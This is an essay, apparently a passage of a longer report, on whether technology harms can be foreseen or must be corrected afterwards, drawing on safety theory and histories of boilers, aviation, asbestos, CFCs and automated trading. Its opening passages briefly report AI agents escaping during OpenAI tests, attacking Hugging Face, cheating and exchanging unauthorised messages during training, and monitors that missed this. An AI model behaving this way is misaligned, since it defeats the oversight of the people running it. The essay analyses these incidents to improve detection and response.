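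Comparing two separate searches can give a rough estimate of how many incidents both missed. Suppose a company finds 30 incidents in its records, outside researchers find 20, and 10 are on both lists. The company has found half of the outsiders' incidents. If it has also found about half of all incidents, there are about 60 in total, and 20 of them are on neither list. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to find the same conspicuous cases, which is likely with AI incidents.

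A collection of cases can show that a kind of act is possible, even if it cannot show how often such acts happen. One well-documented case is enough, and it makes similar cases foreseeable. To learn more, investigators need to know the conditions under which the act happened. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations to establish which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

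### Why surprises look obvious afterwards

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who read only the account gave a British victory a probability of about 34% on average. He gave others the same account but told them that the British had won, and they put it at about 57%. People he told that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory a higher probability instead.

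When the on-call staff let the test go on after the alarm of 27 June, they did not know that an attack on Hugging Face would follow. Their decision may be hard to understand in hindsight. If a monitoring tool raises 300 alarms a month and one of them precedes a serious attack, the staff cannot tell at the time which one it is. To judge the decision fairly, we would need to know how many similar alarms had turned out to be harmless.

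OpenAI's later analysis has a related weakness. It reports that cheating and unauthorised messages between agents became more common or more serious during the research model's training. But OpenAI found this with monitors it had improved after the attack, using what it had learned about the behaviour. The results therefore show what was happening during training without showing what the monitors in use at the time would have detected.

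Memories are also unreliable evidence of what people expected. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) quotes a *Time* magazine report in which an OpenAI employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while". The employee said this after the attack had given older events a new meaning. Records from before an event, such as the complaint about Sydney in November 2022 or the California case that OpenAI discovered in May 2026, are more reliable. These records are the main reason to call the Bing and Medicare cases foreseeable in kind.

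Companies can make such records deliberately, as the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment did when they asked colleagues to rate possible results before publishing the real ones. Before OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, for example, each manager could have written down the probability that agents would escape again within a week. One forecast would prove little, but a year of them would show whether the managers regularly underestimated their agents, and nobody could later claim falsely to have predicted what happened.

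## Preventing harm in advance or recovering from it

Microsoft could limit conversations with its Bing chatbot to five questions even though it couldn't foresee what the chatbot would say in longer ones. Social scientists have long debated how far measures like this can make up for a lack of foresight. They developed their theories while studying laws, factories and power stations.

### Why consequences go unforeseen

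*The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, a short 1936 paper by the American sociologist Robert Merton, gives five reasons why people who act deliberately get results they did not expect. People may be ignorant, because the knowledge they need does not exist or would take too much time and effort to gather. They may make a mistake, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. They may want the immediate result so much that they don't consider later ones. They may feel bound by their values to act whatever the consequences. Finally, a public prediction can change the behaviour it describes. For example, if a shop announces that its returns desk is quiet on Mondays, more customers may come on Mondays.

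Better forecasting methods reduce ignorance and some mistakes, but they help little if a manager ignores the forecast because she wants to launch this month. Merton also pointed out that unforeseen consequences are not necessarily bad.

Another American sociologist, William Ogburn, had already studied how societies respond after a change. In 1922 he argued that machines and other material things often change before the laws, customs and institutions needed to live with them. He called the delay cultural lag. Industrial machinery was injuring large numbers of American workers, and around 25,000 died in 1913, but an injured worker usually had to sue to get any money from the employer. Germany had an accident insurance scheme by 1884, so the idea was available, but most American states adopted one only after 1910. Ogburn thought the delay arose partly because workers felt the need for change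 but society as a whole had to agree to it, and partly because legislatures met only every two years.

Measuring a lag requires deciding when society should have adapted, and people disagree about that. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* reports that critics attacked the concept as subjective. Ogburn had conceded that many cases were a matter of opinion. But his example shows that a society can know about a harm, and even a remedy, and still take decades to act.

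### The dilemma of control

Acting earlier would shorten the lag, but David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why this is hard. People can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them and can still change the technology. Early on, they can change it but don't know enough to justify doing so. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). Collingridge's example was the car, whose design was easy to change in 1908, when nobody could predict the air pollution it would cause.

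A technology gets harder to change because people build other things around it, a process Collingridge called entrenchment. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that groups with an interest in keeping the technology also form. If the kitchen shop closes its telephone line and lets its service staff go, it can no longer switch off its AI agent without first hiring people and reopening the line.

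Forecasts can make entrenchment worse. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling describe what Collingridge called the hedging circle. Planners who expect people to need more electricity build extra power stations just in case, and the plentiful supply encourages people to use more. The forecast then looks correct, although it helped cause the rise in demand.

Collingridge thought that better prediction would not solve the dilemma, and advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, which he called corrigible. A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does only minor damage, which they can soon repair. Large, expensive projects that take years to build and need special infrastructure are hard to correct. Many small power stations leave more options open than a few huge ones, even if their electricity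 costs more.

Croy objects that corrigibility costs money and that nobody can tell early on how much to spend on it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either. Collingridge held that we can judge a system's flexibility from the system alone, without predicting how it will interact with the world. Croy answers that flexibility is a means, worth paying for only if the mistakes it lets us correct are bad enough, and that judging this requires prediction. He recommends the weaker rule that some of the options under development should always be corrigible.

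Croy is right that choosing between prevention and recovery requires some forecast. But a rough forecast may be enough, because a developer can have good reason to expect a serious mistake without knowing what it will be.

### What waiting and stopping are worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed how to put a value on keeping options open. They considered whether to develop a natural area when its future value was uncertain and development would destroy it permanently. The same reasoning applies to adopting a technology.

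Suppose a technology brings a gain of 10 now. Later it will bring either another gain of 10, with probability 0.7, or a loss of 40, with probability 0.3. For simplicity, a later gain counts as much as an immediate one, and stopping in time avoids the whole loss.

| Choice | Payoff now | Expected payoff later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt for good | 10 | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5 | 5 |
| Wait, learn, and adopt only if it is safe | 0 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 7 |
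| Adopt, and stop if it proves dangerous | 10 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 17 |
| Wait, but learn nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who compares only adopting for good with never adopting will adopt, because 5 is more than 0. That is a mistake if waiting would reveal the danger, because waiting is then worth 7. Arrow and Fisher used the term "quasi-option value" for the extra value an option has because it preserves the chance to use new information. This value does not depend on a dislike of risk, since the calculations above use only averages.

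In the last row, nobody can find out whether the technology is safe except by using it. Adoption still has an expected payoff of −5 later, so the person who waited declines it and gets nothing. Even irrevocable adoption would have been better. The case for waiting therefore depends on whether the information will come from another source, such as laboratory tests or another country's earlier experience.

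Being able to stop is worth a lot in both cases. If waiting would reveal the danger, a way to stop is worth up to 10 to a developer, which is the difference between 17 and 7. If waiting would reveal nothing, the next best choice is to adopt for good, and a way to stop is worth up to 12. These calculations support Collingridge's advice, but they also support Croy's objection, because nobody can do them without some idea of the 0.3 and the 40.

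A way of stopping does not have to be reliable if the possible loss is moderate. If it works with probability *q*, adoption is worth 5 + 12*q*, which is better than informative waiting whenever *q* is more than one in six. But if the possible loss is 4,000 instead of 40, the stop has to work more than 119 times in 120, so the choice depends almost entirely on how much people trust it.

### Normal accidents

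The sociologist Charles Perrow argues in *Normal accidents* (1984; updated edition 1999) that two properties together make some accidents inevitable. He developed this theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station.

He calls one of them interactive complexity, meaning that parts of a system can affect one another in ways that nobody designed and that operators can't see or understand at the time. The oil tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi that some charts showed in the wrong place. The gash happened to be where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped in, thinned in the heat and leaked past a shaft into the engine room, though no one had meant the cargo to have any connection with the engine. There it evaporated and exploded. The crew sprayed water on the fire, and the water spread the oil.

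The other property is tight coupling. In a tightly coupled system, things happen fast, the steps have a fixed order, and there is little slack, so people can't pause the process or improvise a substitute. Any safety margin has to be built in from the start, so someone must have foreseen the need for it. Perrow regards universities as complex too, but they are loosely coupled. If a timetabling error sends two classes to one room, one of them can find another room or meet next week.

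Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they follow from what the system is like, not because they happen often. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," he writes. In his theory, adding safeguards can contribute to accidents, because each safeguard adds parts and connections. Tests of a new safety system helped to produce the meltdown at Chernobyl, according to the publisher's description of Perrow's book.

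Perrow also thought that organisations running these systems face contradictory demands. Because the systems are complex, people on the spot must be free to work out what is happening, but because the systems are also tightly coupled, staff must obey fixed procedures instantly. He doubted that an organisation could manage both.

Researchers at Berkeley argued that some organisations can do dangerous work with very few serious accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) found such a record on aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a crowded deck. It attributed this to constant training, several people checking the same thing, and authority that shifts with the situation. A carrier normally runs by rank, but even the most junior sailor on deck who sees a danger must halt flight operations without asking permission. This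 line of research became known as high-reliability theory.

Carriers may be an unusually favourable case. Crews practise the same operation many times a day and can draw on decades of experience. *Organizing for Reliability* acknowledges that the first studies looked at units that did not necessarily represent the whole organisation. A navy that handles landings very well may still be careless about tasks it performs only once a year.

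The two theories are also hard to test against each other. Perrow expects system accidents to be rare, so ten years without one fits both theories. After an accident, a supporter of high-reliability theory can say that the organisation had stopped doing what made it reliable. In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan tried to decide between them by studying near misses with American nuclear weapons. He found enough near misses, some caused partly by safety measures, to side mostly with Perrow, although no accidental nuclear war had happened.

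When people can redesign the system, the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Perrow accepts that better organisation and technology made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled.

### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky asked how a society should divide its efforts between the two approaches. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he defined anticipation as predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage, and resilience as coping with unexpected dangers after they appear and learning to recover. He thought governments relied too much on anticipation.

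Wildavsky argued that most dangers people can imagine will never happen, and money spent preventing those is wasted. Spare money, skills and good communications are useful even against dangers that nobody imagined. Suppose exactly one of 20 equally likely faults will hit the kitchen shop and cost it £100,000. The owner can afford either to rule out one fault of her choice or to train staff to halve the damage from any fault. Ruling out one fault saves £5,000 on average, while the training saves £50,000. But if she knows that one fault has an 80% chance of being the one that hits, ruling it out saves £80,000 on average. Wildavsky likewise favoured anticipation when people know a danger well, expect it to happen and have an effective way to prevent it.

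He added that safety and danger often come from the same source. A vaccine protects many people and harms a few, so a ban would spare those few and expose everybody else to the disease. He therefore opposed a rule that people must prove something harmless before they try it. Such a rule would prevent the small trials through which people learn what is harmful, as in the last row of the table above.

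The reply to Wildavsky draws on the precautionary principle. Governments adopted a well-known version at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992. It holds that when damage might be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. Stronger versions require whoever proposes an activity to show that it is safe. Defenders of precaution point out that people can learn from an error only if it leaves someone able to learn. Learning this way can also be unfair, since the people an experiment harms may not be those who chose it or profit from it. The philosopher Hans Jonas went further in 1979, arguing that when humanity's survival is at stake, we should give more weight to forecasts of bad outcomes than to forecasts of good ones.

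Critics of the stronger versions, notably the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argue that these versions rule out every choice, including doing nothing. Banning a drug, for example, harms the people it would have helped. The Rio version avoids this problem because it requires only measures worth their cost, but it leaves open how to judge the cost when nobody knows the odds. Wildavsky's disagreement with the Rio version is mainly factual. It concerns whether people can limit the damage of a first mistake and whether they could learn the same thing more safely.

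### When recovery can replace foresight

The value of 17 for adopting and stopping in time depended on many assumptions. Together, these theories suggest that people can rely on recovery instead of foresight under five conditions. They must notice the harm, the harm must be bounded, they must be able to trace its cause, they must be able to stop the practice responsible, and they must have enough time between failures to do all this. Each condition is open to a serious objection.

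People can correct a harm only after they notice it, but they usually build monitors for harms they already have in mind. Correcting harms therefore seems to require the same foresight as preventing them. Croy makes this point about air pollution in 1908. General records partly solve this problem, because a count of deaths or complaints can rise for reasons that nobody predicted. But they work badly for small increases in common problems. In a town with about 1,000 deaths from heart disease a year, chance alone can easily move the figure by 60, so a product that kills 20 more people will not stand out.

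Harm is bounded if people can recover from it, unlike the loss of a whole fortune or a life that Knight had in mind. But deciding that harm is bounded requires a forecast of the worst case. People can imagine how almost any new product might lead to disaster, so requiring proof that it won't would rule out nearly everything. Sometimes a limit built into the system can replace the forecast. The shop's £50 cap on each refund limits the total paid only if the payment program also limits how many refunds the agent can grant in a day.

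People who misidentify a cause may choose the wrong remedy. When trained firefighters boarded the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, they opened a door and heard a series of explosions. They assumed that oil was still producing explosive gas and gave up on that part of the ship, but the explosions came from three nearly empty gas cylinders behind the door that had burst in the heat. Arguably, though, people often end a harm before they understand it. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering update within days, before publishing an explanation, because one recent change was clearly the most likely cause. A shop that changed its agent, its courier and its returns policy in the same week might have to undo all three to stop a problem.

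People may be unable to stop a practice because of the entrenchment Collingridge described, or because a firm may not dare to stop while its rivals carry on. Even when people do stop, the danger may continue. A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and at Three Mile Island the operators had to keep coolant moving with two pumps that were not designed to cool the core. One failed fairly quickly, but the other lasted for days, until the coolant could circulate naturally. People therefore have to plan beforehand for both stopping and what happens next.

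The encyclopedia entry *Normal Accidents* explains that components can fail together without causing a normal accident if people have enough time to solve the problem before it becomes critical. People then need time to repair the system and change how they run it before the next failure. However, a long gap between failures can make people forget. Perrow quotes an engineer who feared, after part of his chemical plant failed, that "time will erode the memory of the catastrophe" as staff changed.

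Reports of near misses can remind people of a danger without another disaster. In 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia, partly because of a confusing map. United Airlines had already warned its own pilots about the same hazard through an internal reporting programme, but TWA had no such programme.

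## How societies adapted to earlier technologies

People have taken anything from a month to a century to deal with the harms of a new technology. In 2010 American regulators changed share-trading rules about a month after automated programs helped cause a crash. Britain banned asbestos in 1999, 101 years after a factory inspector reported that its dust was injuring workers. These cases, together with those of steam boilers, airliners and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, suggest what makes the delay long or short.

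### Steam boilers

Robert Fulton began a regular steamboat service on the Hudson River in 1807, and by 1816 exploding boilers were killing people. The historian Louis Hunter estimated that these explosions had killed about 3,270 people in the United States by 1848. People knew that steam under pressure was dangerous, but they could not explain why a boiler that had worked for months would burst, often while the boat was at a dock.

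*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes a common cause of steamboat boiler explosions. The main engine drove the pump that fed water to the boiler, so the pump stopped when the boat did. When the crew kept the fire burning during a stop to save time at departure, the water level fell, and the exposed metal overheated and weakened. Boatmen had noticed that low water was dangerous but did not know why.

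In 1824, after an explosion killed 13 people in New York harbour, members of Congress discussed banning high-pressure engines. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, they had virtually no information about engines or boilers, and the proposal failed. A ban might have left much of the problem unsolved, since low-pressure boilers caused more injuries than high-pressure ones in the early years.

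In 1830 a boiler explosion on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people near Memphis. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to study boiler explosions, a grant that historians consider the first federal funding for scientific research. Between 1831 and 1836 the institute's team ran experiments that included blowing up boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. They also found that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure, so a steady gauge did not prove that the boiler was safe.

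Few people who ran boilers heard about these results. The institute published them in its journal and printed only 500 separate copies. Confusion about the causes continued until at least 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a report with long extracts from the study.

Congress passed the first federal safety law in 1838, a few months after an explosion on the steamboat *Moselle* killed 151 people near Cincinnati. The law required inspections but did not specify what inspectors should check. Inspectors' only pay for the job was the $5 that boat owners gave them for each inspection, so they had little reason to fail a boat. The law also made owners liable for damages, but many had too little money to be worth suing.

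A stronger law followed in 1852. *Steamboat Act of 1852* reports that seven explosions had killed more than 700 people in the previous eight months. That figure may be too high, because Langlois and colleagues' data imply about 390 deaths in 1851 and 1852 combined, though the data cover only the western rivers. Under the new law the government paid the inspectors, who could license engineers. They also had to test every boiler once a year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. A weak boiler would usually leak or split in this test rather than explode, because water, unlike steam, barely expands when the pressure drops.

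Grouping the annual figures for the western rivers shows what happened before and after the 1852 law:

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 38 | 18 |
| 1847–51 | 8.7 | 163 |
| 1853–60 | 2.3 | 72 |

Steamboats had become much safer per mile before the law, mostly through small improvements by mechanics and boilermakers. But traffic grew about 17-fold between the first two periods, so deaths still rose. Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect from the 1838 law. By extending the pre-1852 trend, they estimated that explosions would have been about 2.7 times as common between 1853 and 1860 without the 1852 law. This estimate may overstate the law's effect, because pumps that kept working while boats were docked became widespread just before it passed.

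Even inspected boats could explode, as the overloaded *Sultana* did on the Mississippi in April 1865, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them Union soldiers returning from prison camps. The federal law also did not cover factory boilers. In 1866 a group of engineers and businessmen founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which inspected boilers before insuring them. The company lost money when a boiler it insured burst, so unlike the inspectors of 1838, it had a financial reason to find faults.

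In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts then wrote detailed rules for building boilers, and in 1915, more than a century after Fulton's first steamboat service, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a code that other states could adopt. Most of the lessons in that code came from accidents that killed or injured passengers, crews and factory workers.

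### Commercial aviation

The first scheduled airline began flying passengers across Tampa Bay in 1914. By 1926 American law required the government to investigate accidents and publish their causes. Aircraft crashed often enough in those years that the danger was obvious, but the particular causes continued to surprise engineers.

The British Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. One Comet broke up in the air in January 1954 and another in April, killing 56 people in total, and airlines stopped flying the plane. Government engineers put a complete Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure in its cabin to imitate flights. After the equivalent of 3,057 flights, a crack spread from the corner of an opening in the cabin wall and tore the cabin apart.

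Engineers already knew that repeated stress can crack metal, and the manufacturer had tested a section of cabin through 18,000 pressure cycles. But it had first put that section under twice the normal pressure, which made the metal at the corners more resistant to cracking. The two lost aircraft had not had this treatment and failed after 1,290 and 900 flights. Other manufacturers learned of the problem from the published findings, without losing aircraft of their own.

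Under international rules, the only purpose of an air accident investigation is now to prevent accidents, and investigators should not assign blame. In the late 1950s regulators also began to require flight recorders, which let investigators reconstruct an accident even when nobody survived.

In 1976, two years after the TWA crash in Virginia, the United States started a national system for reporting near misses. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to the space agency NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. The regulator usually waives the penalty for accidentally breaking a rule if the person reported it promptly. NASA has received about two million reports. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports are more useful for finding new hazards than for measuring how common those hazards are.

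Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that airlines worldwide had one passenger death for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, a 39-fold improvement. Better engines, navigation and cockpit warning systems contributed to it, so nobody can say how much is due to the reports.

Aviation continued to produce surprises despite its good safety record. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after software reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The American regulator estimated that without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second crash, in Ethiopia, followed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, and within days of the second, regulators around the world had grounded the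 aircraft. The American regulator had learned of the danger in time to prevent the second crash but had not acted forcefully enough.

### Asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous, heat-resistant mineral that manufacturers put in insulation, brakes and building materials. Gee and Greenberg tell its history in *Asbestos*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). Mining began at Thetford in Canada in 1879. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust consisted of sharp, glass-like particles and had injured workers' lungs.

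A year later, a London doctor named Montague Murray examined a 33-year-old man who had spent ten years in the dustiest room of an asbestos factory. The man told him that ten people had worked there when he started and the other nine were dead. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that factories now took considerable trouble to control the dust, so the disease was less likely than before. Nobody checked the nine deaths, and the inquiry did not list asbestos as a cause of industrial disease. That same year, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile factories.

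By 1918 American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. Boiler insurers had used inspections to make boilers safer, but these companies only avoided the risk, and the workers continued to inhale asbestos dust.

The British government first commissioned a proper health study of asbestos workers in 1928. The study examined 363 workers and found that a quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. Among those who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years, the share was 66%. The true share of workers with the disease was probably higher, because the sample excluded those who had left through illness. Britain introduced the world's first asbestos dust regulations in 1931, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and the authorities had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968.

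People therefore foresaw asbestosis but failed to prevent it. The cancers were less expected. Reports of lung cancer in asbestos workers appeared in the 1930s, and in 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at a factory in Rochdale had ten times the normal risk. The company's directors had tried to stop him publishing. In 1960 doctors in South Africa reported 47 cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, and traced 45 of them to contact with asbestos. Some patients had never worked with asbestos but had played on waste dumps as children. A few months of exposure appeared to be enough to cause the disease, which took about 40 years to develop.

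Strict dust control starting in 1931 would have prevented many of these cancers, although its supporters would have been trying to prevent a different disease. A measure against a known danger can also protect people from an unknown one if both have the same source.

The long delay before illness also made it easy to argue that the problem had been solved. Murray said in 1906 that factories had become cleaner. Nobody could show whether they were clean enough until the people working in them had breathed the dust for 20 years or more. By then the factories were cleaner again, so companies could make the same argument about the new conditions. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna".

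Asbestos did have benefits. It insulated boilers and slowed the spread of fires, and in 1967 the medical journal *The Lancet* argued that it could save more lives than it endangered. That argument grossly underestimated the harm, and substitutes were already available for many uses. Turner Brothers, a large British manufacturer, made almost £9 million in profit in 1965, while a widow of one of its workers might receive £1 a week. Most of the harm and expense fell on workers, their families and public health services, and later also on insurers and the owners of contaminated buildings.

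When Gee and Greenberg wrote their chapter, researchers expected asbestos to kill between 250,000 and 400,000 people in the European Union over the next 35 years. A Dutch study estimated that the Netherlands would have had about 34,000 fewer victims, out of an expected 52,600, if it had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993. Most experts had accepted the link between asbestos and mesothelioma by 1964, so a ban in 1965 could have been based on what was already known.

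### Chlorofluorocarbons

The European Environment Agency's *Conclusions* to the same book distinguish between clearly ignored warnings and harms that people sometimes could not have foreseen. The harm from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) was at first of the second kind. Chemists developed CFCs around 1930 for refrigerators, and manufacturers later used them in aerosol sprays and insulating foam. The gases seemed unusually safe because they were neither flammable nor toxic. But they are so stable that they last long enough to reach the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them up and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields the ground from much of the Sun's ultraviolet radiation.

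Mégie (2006) argues in *From Stratospheric Ozone to Climate Change* that nobody could have taken precautions when CFCs were new, because scientists did not understand the natural balance of ozone until the end of the 1960s. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland identified the danger in 1974, and within a few years several countries moved to restrict CFCs in spray cans. Other uses continued to grow while scientists and industry argued about the evidence.

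In 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by roughly 40% since the 1970s. Scientists had expected some gradual loss of ozone, but nobody had predicted a hole over Antarctica. Their models left out the chemical reactions on the surfaces of ice clouds that speed up ozone destruction. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software flagged them as probable errors, and the British team published first.

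Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before scientists had fully established what caused the ozone hole. It required countries to halve their use of CFCs in stages. Mégie calculated that the stratosphere could tolerate about 200,000 tonnes of emissions a year. World production was about a million tonnes, so a 50% cut would have left it at two and a half times that limit. But the protocol provided for regular reviews of the science, and in 1992 governments agreed to end production altogether.

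CFCs take years to escape from products and several more to reach the stratosphere, where chlorine did not peak until about 2000. A 2022 United Nations assessment projected that ozone over Antarctica would return to its 1980 level around 2066. Mégie estimates that the stratosphere needed five years to remove the chlorine added by each year of production at 1987 levels, so the chlorine added during ten years of indecision would take fifty years to remove.

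He also calculates what would have happened if governments had halved CFC production in 1978 and again in the mid-1980s. In his model, chlorine stays below the level at which the ozone hole appeared, and industry can keep using a small amount of CFCs for essential purposes. Replacing the rest costs about 13% more than the $256 billion he estimates for the actual policy, or about 3% more if future costs count more heavily. Avoiding the hole would probably have been worth the extra cost.

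His comparison covers only a warning that turned out to be right. In the early 1970s, scientists warned that exhaust from supersonic aircraft might destroy ozone, and according to Mégie, that fear later proved unfounded. Taking expensive action on every such warning would have wasted money in the way Wildavsky described.

CFC manufacturers had to develop substitutes, and richer countries set up a fund to help poorer ones switch. CFCs also harm people who had no say in the decision to use them, including those who will live under a thinner ozone layer until the middle of this century.

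### Automated trading

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the prices of thousands of American shares and funds collapsed, and most recovered within about half an hour. The official report by the American regulators of share markets (the SEC) and futures markets (the CFTC) blamed the way several automated programs had interacted. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's account at length.

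At 2:32 p.m. a fund manager began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The price of these contracts follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* points out that the trader could have managed the sale personally but left it to a program. Each minute, the program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

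Trading volume was a poor measure of how many people wanted to buy. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them again, often to one another. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the selling program would sell about 900 in the next. If the fast traders passed the same contracts around until the volume reached 50,000, the program would sell about 4,500, even though no more investors wanted to buy.

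The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28 p.m., the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, though people and programs could still enter or cancel orders. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to rise.

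Meanwhile, many firms' programs had stopped trading because prices had moved beyond the firms' own safety limits. So few buyers and sellers remained that more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60% away from their values a few minutes earlier. Some shares sold for a penny or less and others for $100,000. These extreme prices came largely from stub quotes, which dealers did not expect anyone to accept and posted only because they had to quote some price.

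The exchanges cancelled these trades, but an investor who had sold at half the earlier price had to bear the loss. Each program had done more or less what its designers intended, but the programs' reactions to one another had unforeseen results, much as in the accidents that Perrow described.

Critics dispute how much of the crash the selling program caused. CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, says that more than 250 firms traded the contract during that hour, in a largely orderly market. It also says that the last sharp fall came when several participants sold 1,100 contracts in about half a second. CME Group has an interest in defending its market, but these figures make it harder to blame a single trader. The market data company Nanex argued that the fund's program never offered contracts at a price a buyer was already willing to pay. Menkveld and Yueshen studied the program's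 trades and found that about half of its orders did so.

Kirilenko and colleagues studied trading records for that day and the three days before it. The most active high-frequency traders did not change their pattern when prices fell. They and slower traders of the same type never held more than about 6,000 contracts combined, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. This account explains the crash without a malfunction. It broadly supports the official report, but an early version of the study was one of that report's sources, so the two are not independent.

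Five years later American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016. The official report had not mentioned him, and researchers disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

The first new rule, which took effect in June 2010, stopped trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if their price moved by at least 10% within five minutes. Regulators soon extended the rule to more companies and 344 funds, and then banned stub quotes, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC bans stub quotes blamed for flash-crash losses*. From 2013 they replaced the original halts with price bands, which move with the recent average price, and prevented trades outside the bands.

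On 24 August 2015 the new safeguards helped to cause a different problem, a steep fall in the prices of exchange-traded funds. These funds trade like shares, and their prices normally stay close to the value of what they own. According to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), E-mini contracts had fallen to their 5% limit before the stock market opened. Safeguards then delayed the opening of many shares on the New York Stock Exchange, including nearly half of those held by exchange-traded funds. Without current prices for those shares, traders could not tell what the funds were worth. The fall in fund prices set off repeated halts.

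InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 trading halts on August 24, of which 1,058 affected 327 exchange-traded products. The other 80% had none. Delayed openings cannot fully explain the price swings, because a fund that tracks the Nasdaq exchange also fluctuated wildly, although every Nasdaq share had opened on time.

An older safeguard stops trading in all shares at once. The industry adopted it in 1988, after the Dow Jones index lost 22.6% in one day, and it halted trading only once before 2020, according to the blog of IEX, a stock exchange. Automated selling had contributed to that one-day fall too. The fall on 6 May 2010 was too small to trigger the safeguard, and regulators later lowered the threshold. It then halted trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

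The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, studied those four halts. Investment Executive reports that on average selling pressure eased and returns stabilised afterwards, but the gap between buying and selling prices widened, which made trading more expensive. Global Trading reports that traders tended to hold back before a halt, although some economists had feared they would rush to sell and trigger it. The findings give some reason to think that halts help, although four in one month are not much evidence and the federation represents exchanges that use them.

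### Why some corrections took so much longer

The table gives the main dates for each technology:

| Technology | First commercial use | Harm recognised | Binding response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | 1807 | 1816 | 1838 (weak), 1852 |
| Airliners | 1914 | In the first years | 1926 |
| Asbestos | 1879 | 1898 | 1931 (weak), 1999 (British ban) |
| CFCs | 1930s | 1974 (hypothesis), 1985 (ozone hole) | 1987 |
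| Automated trading | 1980s | 1987 | 1988, 2010 |

People learned fastest when harm soon followed its cause. An airliner that makes four flights a day completes 1,000 flights in about eight months, so a fault like the Comet's shows up quickly. A factory that needed three attempts to find a safe level of asbestos dust, and had to wait 40 years to see the result of each, would take 120 years.

When harm is delayed, people also underestimate how much more is to come. Mégie points out that the ozone loss measurable in the mid-1980s reflected less than a quarter of the CFCs emitted by then.

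Quick feedback did not always give people time to limit the damage. The crash of 6 May was over too quickly for regulators to meet and respond. The five-second pause was possible only because engineers had built it in beforehand, without knowing which programs would cause the next crash. People had plenty of time to limit the harm from asbestos, but they used it badly.

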